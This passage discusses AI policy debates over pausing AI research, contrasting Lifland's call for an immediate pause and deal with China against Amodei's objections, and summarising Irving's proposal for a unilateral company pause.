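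The dispute over pausing immediately is harder to settle. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a deal with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because delay harms people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the gains are modest, a pause would have those drawbacks and might add little safety beyond what testing and a short wait could provide. If progress is about to become ten times as fast, the next five years' worth of progress at today's pace would take six months, so a six-month pause would double the time people have to prepare for it.

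Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way to reduce the harm from a wrong guess. One company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if its competitors didn't follow, losing at most a few months. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.
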